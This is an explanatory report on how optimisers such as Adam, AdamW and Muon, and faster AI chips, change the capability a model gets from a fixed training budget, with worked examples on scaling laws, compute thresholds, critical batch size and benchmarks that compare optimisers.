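# How optimisers and AI chips change the capability obtained from a fixed training budget

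## Training budgets and how gains in efficiency are measured

The training budget of an AI model is the amount of a resource that its developer uses to train it. Researchers and legislators usually state it as training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of numbers that may have a fractional part. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties or safety procedures apply. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) points out that better training methods lower the compute that a given capability requires, so models with that capability fall below a fixed threshold.

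### How training uses up operations

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure, called its architecture. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The parameters start out random, so these probabilities are useless at first. Developers then run the model over a batch of text, which can hold millions of tokens, and compare its predictions with the tokens that actually come next. The average error is called the loss. From the loss they calculate the gradient, which gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. An optimiser uses the gradient to update every parameter, and the process repeats with the next batch. The simplest optimiser, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), changes each parameter in proportion to its gradient,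 while Adam also takes into account the recent history of that gradient. Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of training, in which the model is trained only to predict a huge body of general text.

Two numbers are enough for a good estimate of the compute. For each token, every parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and working out the gradient takes about twice as many operations as that. The total is six operations per parameter per token:

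training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes an open Swiss model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The Apertus team also counted the operations component by component, including some that the formula leaves out, and got 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, 7% more. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters on each token, so only these active parameters go into the formula.

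Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware. Heim and Koessler use the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip with a peak rate of 312 trillion operations per second (FLOP/s), which would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that rate. Real runs fall well short of the peak because chips wait for data from memory and from one another, so the estimate must be multiplied by the utilisation, the share of the peak actually achieved. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38–43% for the training of Meta's Llama 3.1. *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026), on a smaller model from an Italian company, reports an average of 21% over 235,000 A100-hours of pretraining. That makes 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP, and later stages bring the total to 5.7 × 10^22. Applying the formula to the model's 3 billion active parameters and 2.5 trillion tokens gives only 4.5 × 10^22, so two reasonable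 methods differ by about a fifth on the same run. Heim and Koessler found no standard procedure in 2024, though they thought the details mattered little while the compute of the largest runs was growing fourfold a year.

A bigger ambiguity is which stages of training to include in the total. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, partly because later stages usually added only about 1% at the time. That figure is now out of date. A newsletter essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, describes later training for reasoning as a main focus of the leading laboratories. It adds that too few of them publish the compute used for this training to establish a reliable trend.

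### Operations, chip-hours, money and energy

A developer can measure the same training run in operations, chip-hours, money or energy, and the conversion rates between them vary from run to run. Chip-hours measure how long the accelerators worked. Accelerators are chips built for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks, such as GPUs and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). The main Apertus run took about 6 million GPU-hours. Cost figures are often chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), for example, multiplies 2.788 million GPU-hours by $2 to get the much-quoted cost of the Chinese model, $5.576 million.

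Energy figures can be just as indirect. Hernández-Cano and colleagues put Apertus at 5 gigawatt-hours by assuming that 4,096 chips ran for 90 days at 560 watts each. That is 8.8 million GPU-hours, including overheads. The main run took 6 million GPU-hours, which would come to 3.4 gigawatt-hours at the same wattage. The report on the successor model, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), also uses 560 watts. The logged training runs took about 2 million GPU-hours, while the whole project was allocated 9 million, so a budget for the final runs can leave out much of the compute set aside for a project.

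GPU-hours at similar prices can deliver very different amounts of computation. For the Italian model, EngGPT2, Ciarfaglia and colleagues assumed €2 per GPU-hour, close to DeepSeek's $2. By the formula, DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 1.2 × 10^18 per GPU-hour. That is about five times EngGPT2's 2.3 × 10^17 per GPU-hour, though DeepSeek used newer chips.

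Whether a better chip or a better optimiser matters to a given budget depends on the unit in which the budget is fixed. Suppose a developer has $10 million and rents chips at $2 an hour. That pays for 5 million chip-hours, and if each chip sustains 300 trillion FLOP/s (about what the Apertus figures imply), the run comes to 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP. If a new chip is twice as fast at the same rent, the same $10 million pays for 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, and the developer can train a better model. A developer who instead keeps the run at 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP gets the same model as before, but in half the time and for $5 million.

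With an optimiser that is twice as efficient, the old chip and the old 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP produce a model that the previous optimiser could have matched only with 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer with the better optimiser therefore stays below the threshold of 10^25 operations, while a developer who trains an equally good model on the faster chip crosses it and comes under the rule.

The example assumes that both chips do the same arithmetic. Newer chips are faster partly because they represent numbers with fewer bits, which can also affect the result of training. The Apertus team tried 8-bit arithmetic late in the training of a smaller, 8-billion-parameter model. Throughput rose by 26%, but after another 300 billion tokens the loss had climbed enough that they went back to the earlier format.

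### Loss and the basic scaling law

Researchers usually compare models trained with equal compute by their pretraining loss on held-out text, meaning text that the developers kept out of training. The loss is the average of −ln p over the tokens in that text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that was always certain and always right would score zero. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a loss of 1.9 corresponds to a perplexity of about 6.7, the same uncertainty as choosing among 6.7 equally likely tokens. Both measures depend on the choice of text and on how the tokenizer splits it, so figures from different test sets are not comparable. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), writing as OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes perplexity as a common metric for comparing developers and informing shared safety standards.

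Loss falls with compute in a regular way. The basic scaling law is

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

where C is training compute and E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of training removes because text is partly unpredictable. The rest is the reducible part, and the exponent α sets how fast it shrinks. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, fitted the law to small Transformers, the architecture behind almost all current language models, and obtained E = 1.9 and α = 0.093. Doubling the compute multiplies the reducible part by 2^(−0.093), or 0.94. A method that makes training twice as efficient has the same effect, so a twofold gain removes about 6% of the reducible loss. If the loss was 2.9, it falls to 2.84. To halve the reducible part at this exponent, a developer needs about 1,700 times the compute.

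The exponent varies between studies. Gundlach and colleagues cite values from 0.092 to 0.106 in a comparable study, and 0.154 from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind in 2022, who used different data and a different way of splitting text into tokens. With an exponent of 0.154, a doubling removes 10%.

A law in C alone also takes for granted that the developer divides the compute sensibly between model size and data. Hoffmann's group fitted a formula, known as Chinchilla after their model, that separates the two. For N parameters and D tokens it reads

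L = 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28 + 1.69

For a model with the size and training data of Apertus, the two reducible terms are almost equal and the formula gives a loss of 1.857. A model ten times as large, trained on a tenth of the data, would use the same 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, but the formula gives it a loss of 1.888, which a well-balanced run could reach with about a third of the operations. These values come from the curve for Hoffmann's data and are not predictions for Apertus itself. Even with the chip and optimiser fixed, the loss from a given number of operations depends on how the developer divides them between model size and training data.

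Loss is also only a proxy for capability. Heim and Koessler note that abilities can appear to jump while loss declines gently, and that on a few tasks larger models did worse than smaller ones, in some cases recovering with further scale. Small differences in loss can also matter a great deal. *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures for log-perplexity, another name for loss, as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, although users found the two models very different. Training after the pretraining stage can also make a model much more useful without any gain in pretraining efficiency. A twofold efficiency gain is therefore a fairly exact measure in terms of loss but only a rough guide to what people can do with the model.

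### Compute-equivalent gain

A drop in loss is an awkward measure of improvement because the same drop takes more compute when the loss is already lower. Researchers therefore measure how much compute a new method saves. Gundlach and colleagues define the compute-equivalent gain as a function f(C), such that if the old method reaches some performance with compute C, the new method reaches it with C/f(C). If the old method needs 10^24 FLOP and the new one needs 5 × 10^23, then f(10^24) = 2.

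Writing the gain as a function leaves open whether it is the same at every scale. Plot reducible loss against compute with both axes logarithmic, and each method becomes a straight line whose steepness is its exponent. Two methods with equal exponents give parallel lines, and f is a constant. If the new method has the steeper line, the gain is scale-dependent, and setting the two scaling laws equal, with the same irreducible loss, shows how it grows:

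f(C) = k × C^(1 − α_old/α_new)

where k is a constant. Gundlach and colleagues found an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM, the type of network that Transformers displaced after 2017, against 0.093 for a modern Transformer. The power of C is then 0.28, so every tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the Transformer's advantage. Within the range of their experiments the gain was 7.9-fold at a weak level of performance and 29-fold at a stronger one. When they took the modern Transformer and undid four refinements made since 2017, the exponent hardly moved (0.089), and they treat the combined gain from those four as constant.

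A small experiment can measure a constant gain that still holds at a million times the compute. When the gain depends on scale, researchers have to extrapolate to estimate a new method's effect on the largest runs, and the further they extrapolate, the more a small error in either exponent distorts the estimate.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain over a stated reference method, so it expresses the gain in the same units as the budget. A run of 10^24 FLOP with a method three times as efficient as the reference has an effective compute of 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the gain depends on scale, the multiplier is the value of f at the compute the reference method would have needed. Effective compute also depends on the choice of reference. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of Transformers with mixture-of-experts layers and increasingly large budgets.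 The gain of the series grows by about 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, but stays at a factor of two when measured against ordinary Transformers.

A step change is a discrete gain from one innovation, while a steady trend is improvement at a roughly even rate, usually the sum of many small advances. Regulators could plan for a trend, for instance by lowering a threshold on a schedule, but a step would come without such notice. Records over time do not always show which took place. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute of notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, a gain that grows as C^0.28 rises by almost half each year with no further invention, so a single step can look like a trend. A trend may also speed up without any step. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fit two straight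 lines to OpenAI's loss figures, and the line after February 2026 falls about seven times as steeply as the one before. A step change would instead appear as a sudden drop, followed by a return to the old slope.

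## How Adam works and why it should help: the theory

A better optimiser lowers the loss further with each update and adds almost no arithmetic. Computing the gradient takes six operations per parameter per token, or about six million per parameter for a batch of a million tokens. Adam needs only a dozen or so more per parameter to turn the gradient into an update.

### From SGD to Adam

SGD with momentum keeps a running sum m of each parameter's past gradients, in which older gradients count for less, and moves the parameter against it:

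m ← β × m + g

θ ← θ − η × m

Here θ is the parameter, g is its gradient on the current batch, and β, often 0.9, sets how slowly the influence of old gradients fades. Steps build up when the gradients from successive batches point in the same direction and partly cancel when they point in opposite directions. The developer chooses the learning rate η, a small number that is the same for all parameters.

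Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, gave each parameter a step size of its own. Their optimiser keeps two running averages per parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square:

m ← β₁ × m + (1 − β₁) × g

v ← β₂ × v + (1 − β₂) × g²

Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first. Adam corrects this bias with factors that depend on t, the number of updates so far, and then takes the step:

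m̂ = m / (1 − β₁^t) and v̂ = v / (1 − β₂^t)

θ ← θ − η × m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

The default settings are η = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10^−8. With these values, m covers roughly the last ten batches and v roughly the last thousand. ε only prevents division by zero.

Suppose the learning rate is 0.001 and, on the first batch, one parameter has a gradient of 10 and another has a gradient of 0.01. SGD moves them by 0.01 and 0.00001, a thousandfold difference. In Adam, m is 1 for the first parameter and 0.001 for the second, and v is 0.1 and 0.0000001. The bias correction turns m back into the gradients, 10 and 0.01, and v into their squares, 100 and 0.0001. Adam then divides each corrected m by the square root of the corrected v, which gives 1 for both parameters, so both move by 0.001, apart from a difference of one part in a million due to ε. Without the correction, both steps would be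 about three times as large.

After that, the length of a step depends on how consistent the gradient is. A parameter whose gradient stays at 10 keeps moving by 0.001 per step. If the gradient flips between 10 and −10 from batch to batch, the positive and negative values nearly cancel in m while v stays at 100, and the steps shrink to about a twentieth of that length.

Adam needs more memory than SGD with momentum because it stores two extra numbers per parameter instead of one. For a model with 70 billion parameters, Adam's averages take up 560 gigabytes at 32 bits per number, four times as much as the parameters themselves at 16 bits.

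Adam builds on two earlier optimisers. AdaGrad (2011) divides each parameter's gradient by the square root of the sum of that parameter's past squared gradients. This works well for rare features, but the sum can only grow, so the steps tend to shrink. RMSProp (2012) replaces the sum with a running average, so old gradients gradually lose influence. It has no bias correction, and Kingma and Ba found that training without it often diverged when β₂ was close to 1.

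AdamW, the variant that became standard for language models, changes how training keeps the parameters small. Developers used to add a penalty on large parameters to the loss, which adds a term λθ to the gradient. With SGD, this shrinks every parameter by the same fraction at each step. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, pointed out that Adam divides the penalty term by √v̂ as well. A parameter with gradients around 10 then shrinks a thousand times more slowly than one with gradients around 0.01. AdamW therefore keeps the shrinkage, called weight decay, out of the gradient. In the notation of *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (2025), but with ε written out, the update becomes

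θ ← θ − η × (m̂ / (√v̂ + ε) + λ × θ)

On image recognition tasks, Loshchilov and Hutter measured a 15% relative improvement in test error over Adam with the penalty.

### Why Adam does better on Transformers

Well-tuned SGD usually matches Adam on convolutional networks, the standard architecture for images before Transformers, but it falls well behind on Transformer language models at the batch sizes developers normally use. Researchers have tried to explain this difference through gradient noise, the word frequencies of text and the structure of the Transformer.

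A batch is a sample of the training data, so its gradient differs from the gradient over all the data. Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?*, measured this error for BERT, an early Transformer language model, and for ResNet50, a convolutional network. In ResNet50 the errors clustered around a typical size. In BERT they were heavy-tailed, meaning that a few batches had enormous errors, and the estimated variance had not settled even as the number of samples approached ten million. One such batch can move SGD's parameters far in the wrong direction, while Adam's division by √v̂ limits its effect. Clipping, which caps the length of the whole gradient, should protect SGD in the same way, but in their experiments it only narrowed the gap between SGD and Adam. A method that capped each parameter's gradient separately beat Adam on BERT.

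Larger batches average out gradient noise, so if noise were the main cause of the gap between SGD and Adam, the gap should shrink as batches grow. Kunstner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap*, raised the batch size on small language models until every update used practically the whole dataset. The gap was as large as before, or larger. They also tried sign descent, which moves every parameter by the same amount, in a direction set by the sign of its gradient. With full batches and momentum, sign descent closed most of the gap. Adam becomes sign descent if both of its averages use only the current gradient, since g/√(g²) is either 1 or −1. So the equal step sizes seem to matter more than the protection against noise, but the experiment does not explain why equal steps suit language models.

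Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, attribute Adam's advantage to rare words, which together make up a large part of any text. They start from a simplified model in which each word has its own parameter, with a gradient proportional to the word's frequency. Suppose one word makes up 10% of the text and another 0.01%. At the learning rate that fits the common word in one step, SGD removes only 0.1% of the rare word's remaining error per step, leaving 37% after 1,000 steps. At more than twice that rate, the common word's parameter would overshoot by more at each step. Sign descent moves both parameters by the same amount at each step.

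Researchers training GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, found that SGD made little or no progress on the rarest words. They then reproduced the effect with images by adding about 10,000 new classes, with five images each, to MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, so that rare classes made up half the data. Gradient descent had learned the original digits without trouble, but it made almost no progress on the rare half, while Adam learned both halves.

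This explanation does not cover every case either. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, trained a Transformer on the human genome one letter at a time, which gives only five tokens with nearly equal frequencies. Adam still outperformed SGD. It also did better at predicting a chemical property of molecules, a task that has no classes. They then repeated one of the 2024 tests, which used photographs with many rare classes, but added clipping and used a more modern Transformer. The gap shrank by about 93%. Rare classes can slow SGD down, but Adam can outperform SGD without them, and its lead may be small even when they are present.

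Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Why Transformers Need Adam*, compared the curvature of the loss in Transformers and convolutional networks. Curvature is how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. High curvature calls for short steps, to avoid overshooting, and low curvature for long ones. The spread of curvatures across the whole model was similar in both architectures. But curvatures varied widely between blocks of parameters in Transformers, for example between the embeddings and a matrix in an attention layer, and hardly varied between blocks in convolutional networks.

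An experiment tested whether the arrangement of curvatures across blocks matters, using an artificial loss with nine curvatures: 1, 2, 3, 99, 100, 101, 4998, 4999 and 5000. When each group of similar values had its own block, Adam clearly beat gradient descent, whose single learning rate cannot suit blocks that need very different step sizes. When each block had one low, one middle and one high value, the two did about equally well, although the nine values were the same.

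Among the models Zhang, Chen and colleagues measured, a vision Transformer had the greatest differences between blocks, and they report that SGD did much worse than Adam on it. But Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues found little gap for vision Transformers on balanced data, and in a test by Zhang, Islamov and colleagues SGD reached a loss about 12% lower than Adam's. The evidence on convolutional networks is also unsettled. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026), a later account of the block theory, says only that similar blocks "may explain" why Adam has no advantage on them. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues found that SGD beat Adam on a convolutional network, but that Adam beat SGD once they changed the network's normalisation, activation function and type of convolution.

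*Is your batch size the problem?* (Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto, 2025) found that SGD can match Adam on a language model if the batches are small enough, but falls behind as they grow. None of the three explanations accounts for this. Small batches are noisier, so if noise were the cause, SGD should do worse with them. Rare words are just as rare in small batches, and the curvature at the start of training does not depend on the batch size.

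Srećković and colleagues suggest an explanation based on sign descent. Suppose a parameter's true gradient is 0.01, and the gradients from single examples have a standard deviation of 1. A single example gives the right sign only 50.4% of the time, so nearly all the movement cancels out. With 100 examples the sign is right 54% of the time, and with 10,000 it is right 84% of the time. The average movement per step rises from 0.8% of the full step length to 8%, then 68%. At a given learning rate, SGD's average step is the same for every batch size, so larger batches reduce its noise but do not speed it up.

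Zhang, Islamov and colleagues saw the same shift towards Adam on text, images, genomes and molecules, though the batch size at which Adam took the lead varied widely. Adam led on the genome even with batches of one, while SGD was still ahead on ResNet50 with batches of 65,536 images. Their mathematical model allows for all these outcomes. For a simple loss with fixed curvatures, which method has the better theoretical guarantee depends on r, the sum of the curvatures divided by the largest one. If r is greater than the cube root of the number of parameters (about 370 for a model with 50 million), SGD has the better guarantee at every batch size. If r is smaller, sign descent has the better guarantee, either at every batch size or above some batch size.

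### Critical batch size

Developers of large models need large batches to train on many chips at once. In data parallelism, each chip computes the gradient on its own share of the batch, and the chips then average their results. Because each update depends on the one before, extra chips cannot start on later updates. They can only take a share of a larger batch, and beyond a certain size, enlarging the batch brings little further benefit.

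McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, explain why. The gradient from a very small batch is mostly noise, so doubling the batch makes the update almost twice as useful. The gradient from a very large batch is already close to exact, so doubling it again costs twice as much and gains almost nothing. In their model, the progress from one update with batch size B is

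ΔL(B) = ΔL_max / (1 + B_noise / B)

B_noise, the gradient noise scale, is roughly the variance of the gradient between examples, summed over all parameters and divided by the squared length of the average gradient. When B equals B_noise, an update makes half the maximum progress. Over a whole run, the number of updates S and the amount of data E needed to reach a given loss are

S = S_min × (1 + B_crit / B)

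E = E_min × (1 + B / B_crit)

where B_crit, the critical batch size, equals E_min / S_min. As an example, take a model with a billion parameters that needs at least 100,000 updates and at least 100 billion tokens, so that the critical batch size is a million tokens:

| Batch size (tokens) | Updates | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,100,000 | 110 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 |
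| 1 million | 200,000 | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10^21 |
| 10 million | 110,000 | 1.1 trillion | 6.6 × 10^21 |

Raising the batch size from one million to ten million tokens cuts the number of updates by 45% but takes 5.5 times the compute. If a better optimiser raises the critical batch size to ten million tokens and leaves the minimum amount of data unchanged, a run with batches of a million tokens needs 110 billion tokens instead of 200 billion, a compute-equivalent gain of 1.8. With batches of 100,000 tokens, the gain is only 1.09. The same optimiser can therefore look much better on a large cluster than in a small experiment.

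The critical batch size depends on the optimiser. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?*, analysed a simple loss with fixed curvatures and noisy gradients. Rescaling the gradient to even out the curvatures speeds up the slow directions but also amplifies their noise, which a larger batch can reduce. They then trained real networks, including a small Transformer. The critical batch size was larger for Adam than for SGD with momentum, and largest for K-FAC, which uses matrices to approximate the curvature. Srećković and colleagues estimated that the critical batch size for SGD on language models is close to one sequence of text.

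These figures are rough. McCandlish and colleagues found that the noise scale predicts the largest useful batch only to within an order of magnitude, and that it rises during training as the loss falls. Researchers often estimate the critical batch size by looking for a bend in a plot, but *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) points out that a curve can have several bends, none of them at the critical batch size.

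### From single numbers to whole matrices

Adam scales each parameter separately, although most of a Transformer's parameters belong to large matrices. A matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. Suppose the gradient of a 2 × 2 matrix has the rows (5.5, 4.5) and (4.5, 5.5). Its singular values are 10 and 1. Adam's first step uses only the signs of the entries. All four are positive, so they all move by the same amount. Before scaling by the learning rate, this update has singular values of 2 and 0, so it leaves out the weaker direction. An update with the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) would move equally far in both directions, which is what matrix-based optimisers aim for.

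Shampoo does so with two extra matrices for each weight matrix W. If G is the gradient of W, then L is a running average of GGᵀ, which records how the rows of the gradient vary together, and R is a running average of GᵀG, which does the same for the columns. The update is

W ← W − η × L^(−1/4) × G × R^(−1/4)

SOAP uses L and R to rotate the gradient into coordinates in which rows and columns are roughly uncorrelated, runs Adam in those coordinates, and rotates the result back. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) notes that SOAP is the same as AdamW if the rotation changes nothing. SOAP needs much more memory than Adam, though. For a square matrix, it stores about six numbers per parameter, while Adam stores two.

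Without its running averages, Shampoo's update has the same directions as the gradient, but all its singular values are 1. Muon aims for this result directly and skips L and R. Magakyan, Parrilo and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon*, describe the procedure, which for each weight matrix comes to four steps:

1. Add the new gradient to the momentum matrix: M ← μ × M + G.
2. Divide M by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result, X, has singular values between 0 and 1.
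3. Repeat five times: X ← 2X − 1.5 × XXᵀX + 0.5 × (XXᵀ)²X.
4. Update the weights: W ← W − η × X.

The third step, a Newton-Schulz iteration, keeps the directions of the matrix and, in each round, changes every singular value x to 2x − 1.5x³ + 0.5x⁵. Suppose the momentum matrix has singular values of 10, 1 and 0.1. The division makes them 0.995, 0.0995 and 0.00995, and after five rounds they are 1.00, 1.00 and 0.31. The strongest direction was 100 times as strong as the weakest and is now about three times as strong. Exact orthogonalisation would make all three values equal to 1, but it takes a lot of compute for large matrices, while the approximation needs little more than matrix multiplications. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, five rounds take about 120,000 operations per parameter, or 2% of the compute for a batch of a million tokens.

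Muon stores only the momentum, one number per parameter, so it needs less memory than AdamW. It works only on matrices, and most developers who use it train the embeddings, normalisation layers and output layer with AdamW.

Magakyan and colleagues found that one singular value in the momentum matrices was often ten or more times as large as the rest during training, so a plain momentum step would go mostly in one direction. They also tested how many directions Muon has to equalise. Keeping only the strongest half did little harm, but keeping only the strongest tenth made training around 50% less token-efficient. Muon's approximation fails for very small singular values, and those below about 0.003 after the division come out at 0.1 or less. As models grow, the singular values in some late layers shrink almost in proportion, so five rounds may be enough for a small model and too few for a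 very large one. DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese model, was trained with ten rounds.

Early tests have given conflicting results on whether Muon also works better than AdamW with very large batches. Khona and colleagues report that Muon and SOAP stayed efficient with batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW got worse. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which each expert processes only a small share of the batch, so huge batches cause problems mainly in the shared layers. *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025), however, reports that Muon's lead over AdamW narrowed at the largest batch sizes in a test on an ordinary model with 320 million parameters.

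### What the theorems guarantee

Theory gives plausible mechanisms for Adam's advantage but no reliable figure for its compute-equivalent gain. Kingma and Ba offered a proof that Adam's average excess loss over T updates falls at least as fast as 1/√T when the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped and much simpler than a neural network's loss. That rate only matches the best guarantees for other methods. Later work showed that Adam can fail to converge even on convex problems. Kunstner, Chen and colleagues observe that standard analyses can show at most that Adam does not do much worse than gradient descent.

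Zhang, Chen and colleagues come closer to estimating Adam's speedup with their nine curvatures. Gradient descent needs a number of steps proportional to the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, which is 5,000. Their bound for Adam instead uses the largest such ratio within a single block, multiplied by a factor that depends on the starting point. That factor was at most 1,000 in about two thirds of their simulations. They treat the ratio within a block as roughly 1 and conclude that Adam could be five times faster. But the block with curvatures 1, 2 and 3 has a ratio of 3, which reduces the speedup to about 1.7 times. The proof also leaves out momentum and fixes v at its first value. In a real run, the curvatures change during training and every gradient is noisy, so researchers have to measure the gain by training the same model with both optimisers.

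## Controlled experiments on optimisers

A comparison of two optimisers on the same model and text is fair only if each runs with settings that suit it, and much of the disagreement in this field comes from differences in how the optimisers were tuned.

### Adam against SGD

Srećković and colleagues trained a Transformer with 160 million parameters on 1.3 billion tokens at three batch sizes. They tuned the learning rate and momentum of both optimisers and measured perplexity on 100 million held-out tokens.

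| Tokens per batch | Updates | Perplexity with Adam | Perplexity with SGD | Adam's gain (rough) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33,000 | 40,000 | 28.77 | 30.76 | 1.2 |
| 131,000 | 10,000 | 28.20 | 33.08 | 1.6 |
| 524,000 | 2,500 | 29.36 | 65.94 | 7 |

The last column uses the Chinchilla formula to convert the perplexities into compute-equivalent gains. At the smallest batch size, SGD's loss was 0.067 higher than Adam's. The formula's data term is 1.15 for 1.3 billion tokens, and adding 0.067 gives its value for 1.06 billion tokens. SGD therefore did about as well as Adam would have with 1.2 times less data. At the largest batch size, it did about as well as Adam would have with a seventh of the data. Hoffmann's group fitted the formula to different text and a different training recipe, so these factors are rough.

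All the runs used the same amount of text, so those with the largest batches made only a sixteenth as many updates as those with the smallest. Srećković and colleagues then varied the batch size and the number of updates independently to separate their effects. SGD did work with large batches, but very slowly. It kept improving with more updates and gradually closed the gap with Adam. With batches of 33,000 tokens, it overtook Adam in the longest run, which had four times as many updates as the run in the table.

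The result also held for larger models. With batches of about 16,000 tokens, SGD finished ahead of Adam on a 410-million-parameter model after 500,000 updates and on a one-billion-parameter model after 850,000. Adam might have done better with a higher β₂, though. Srećković and colleagues fixed β₂ at 0.95, so Adam's average of squared gradients covered only about the last 20 batches, which is very little text when batches are this small. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, got better results from AdamW with a β₂ of 0.999 than with 0.95 in long runs on a small model.

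Another of Srećković's experiments tested why SGD does worse than Adam with large batches by combining the direction of one optimiser's update with the length of the other's. Steps in Adam's direction with SGD's length did about as well as Adam, while steps in SGD's direction with Adam's length did about as badly as SGD. SGD therefore does badly with large batches mainly because it moves the parameters in a poor direction. That would explain why clipping the whole gradient, which changes only its length, kept SGD from diverging but did not let it catch up with Adam.

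Gundlach and colleagues measured Adam's gain directly on a much smaller model, with 3.6 million parameters. With batches of 64 short sequences (about 8,000 tokens in total), SGD needed 1.67 times as much compute as AdamW to reach the same loss. That is a larger gap than Srećković's at a smaller batch size. However, the runs were short (fewer than 10,000 updates) and the target loss was high, and SGD tends to catch up late in training. They also trained a range of model sizes with each optimiser and found nearly the same scaling exponent for both. Adam's advantage over SGD therefore looks like a constant factor, at least for models with up to a few tens of millions of parameters.

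SGD was unstable in these experiments, and Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up with batches of more than 128 sequences, or 16,000 tokens. Srećković and colleagues trained a usable model with batches eight times as large, which suggests that careful tuning can raise this limit somewhat.

Across these experiments, Adam's gain per operation ranged from none to 1.7-fold when batches were small. Adam contributed more by making large batches usable. Training on the 15 trillion tokens of Apertus in batches of 16,000 tokens would take more than 900 million updates. At ten updates a second, that is almost three years, and each of the 4,096 chips would process only four tokens per update. With a small budget, SGD might have produced nearly as good a model as Adam did, but a developer with thousands of chips could not have used it to train efficiently on a large budget.

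### Ten rivals to AdamW

Papers that introduce a new optimiser often claim that it trains language models twice as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025, revised October 2026) compares ten such optimisers in a common test. It covers models with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters, trained on one to eight times the Chinchilla amount of data (about 20 tokens per parameter).

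Wen and colleagues put most of their work into tuning each optimiser. They changed one setting at a time, kept the new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and continued until no single change helped. They did this for six combinations of model size and data. For six more, they tuned only the settings whose best value had shifted with scale. A full search for every optimiser would have taken too much compute for the 1.2-billion-parameter models, so they fitted formulas to the best settings found so far and extrapolated.

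The researchers measured speed in tokens. For each model size, they fitted a curve to AdamW's loss at different amounts of data and used it to estimate how many tokens AdamW would need to match another optimiser's loss. The other optimiser's speedup is that number divided by the number of tokens it used itself. Because the model and the compute per token stay the same, this speedup is also very nearly a compute-equivalent gain.

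The largest speedup over AdamW was 1.4×, well below 2×, and it occurred on the smallest model. The fastest optimisers, Muon, SOAP and Kron, were all matrix-based. Optimisers that scale each parameter separately, as AdamW does, had average speedups below 1.2×. Muon was ahead at the Chinchilla amount of data, but SOAP and Kron overtook it at about eight times that amount.

The gains shrank as the models grew. The best speedups were about 1.3 on the 300- and 520-million-parameter models and about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters. At that largest size, NAdamW, a minor variant of AdamW with a look-ahead form of momentum, did as well as Muon. After 193 billion tokens, the AdamW model averaged 67.2% on ten benchmarks and the Muon model 67.0%, so the small improvement in loss had no visible effect on capability. Scaling laws that Wen and colleagues fitted to 16 runs predict that Muon would do slightly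 worse than AdamW on a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the Chinchilla amount of data.

### How comparisons create or hide gains

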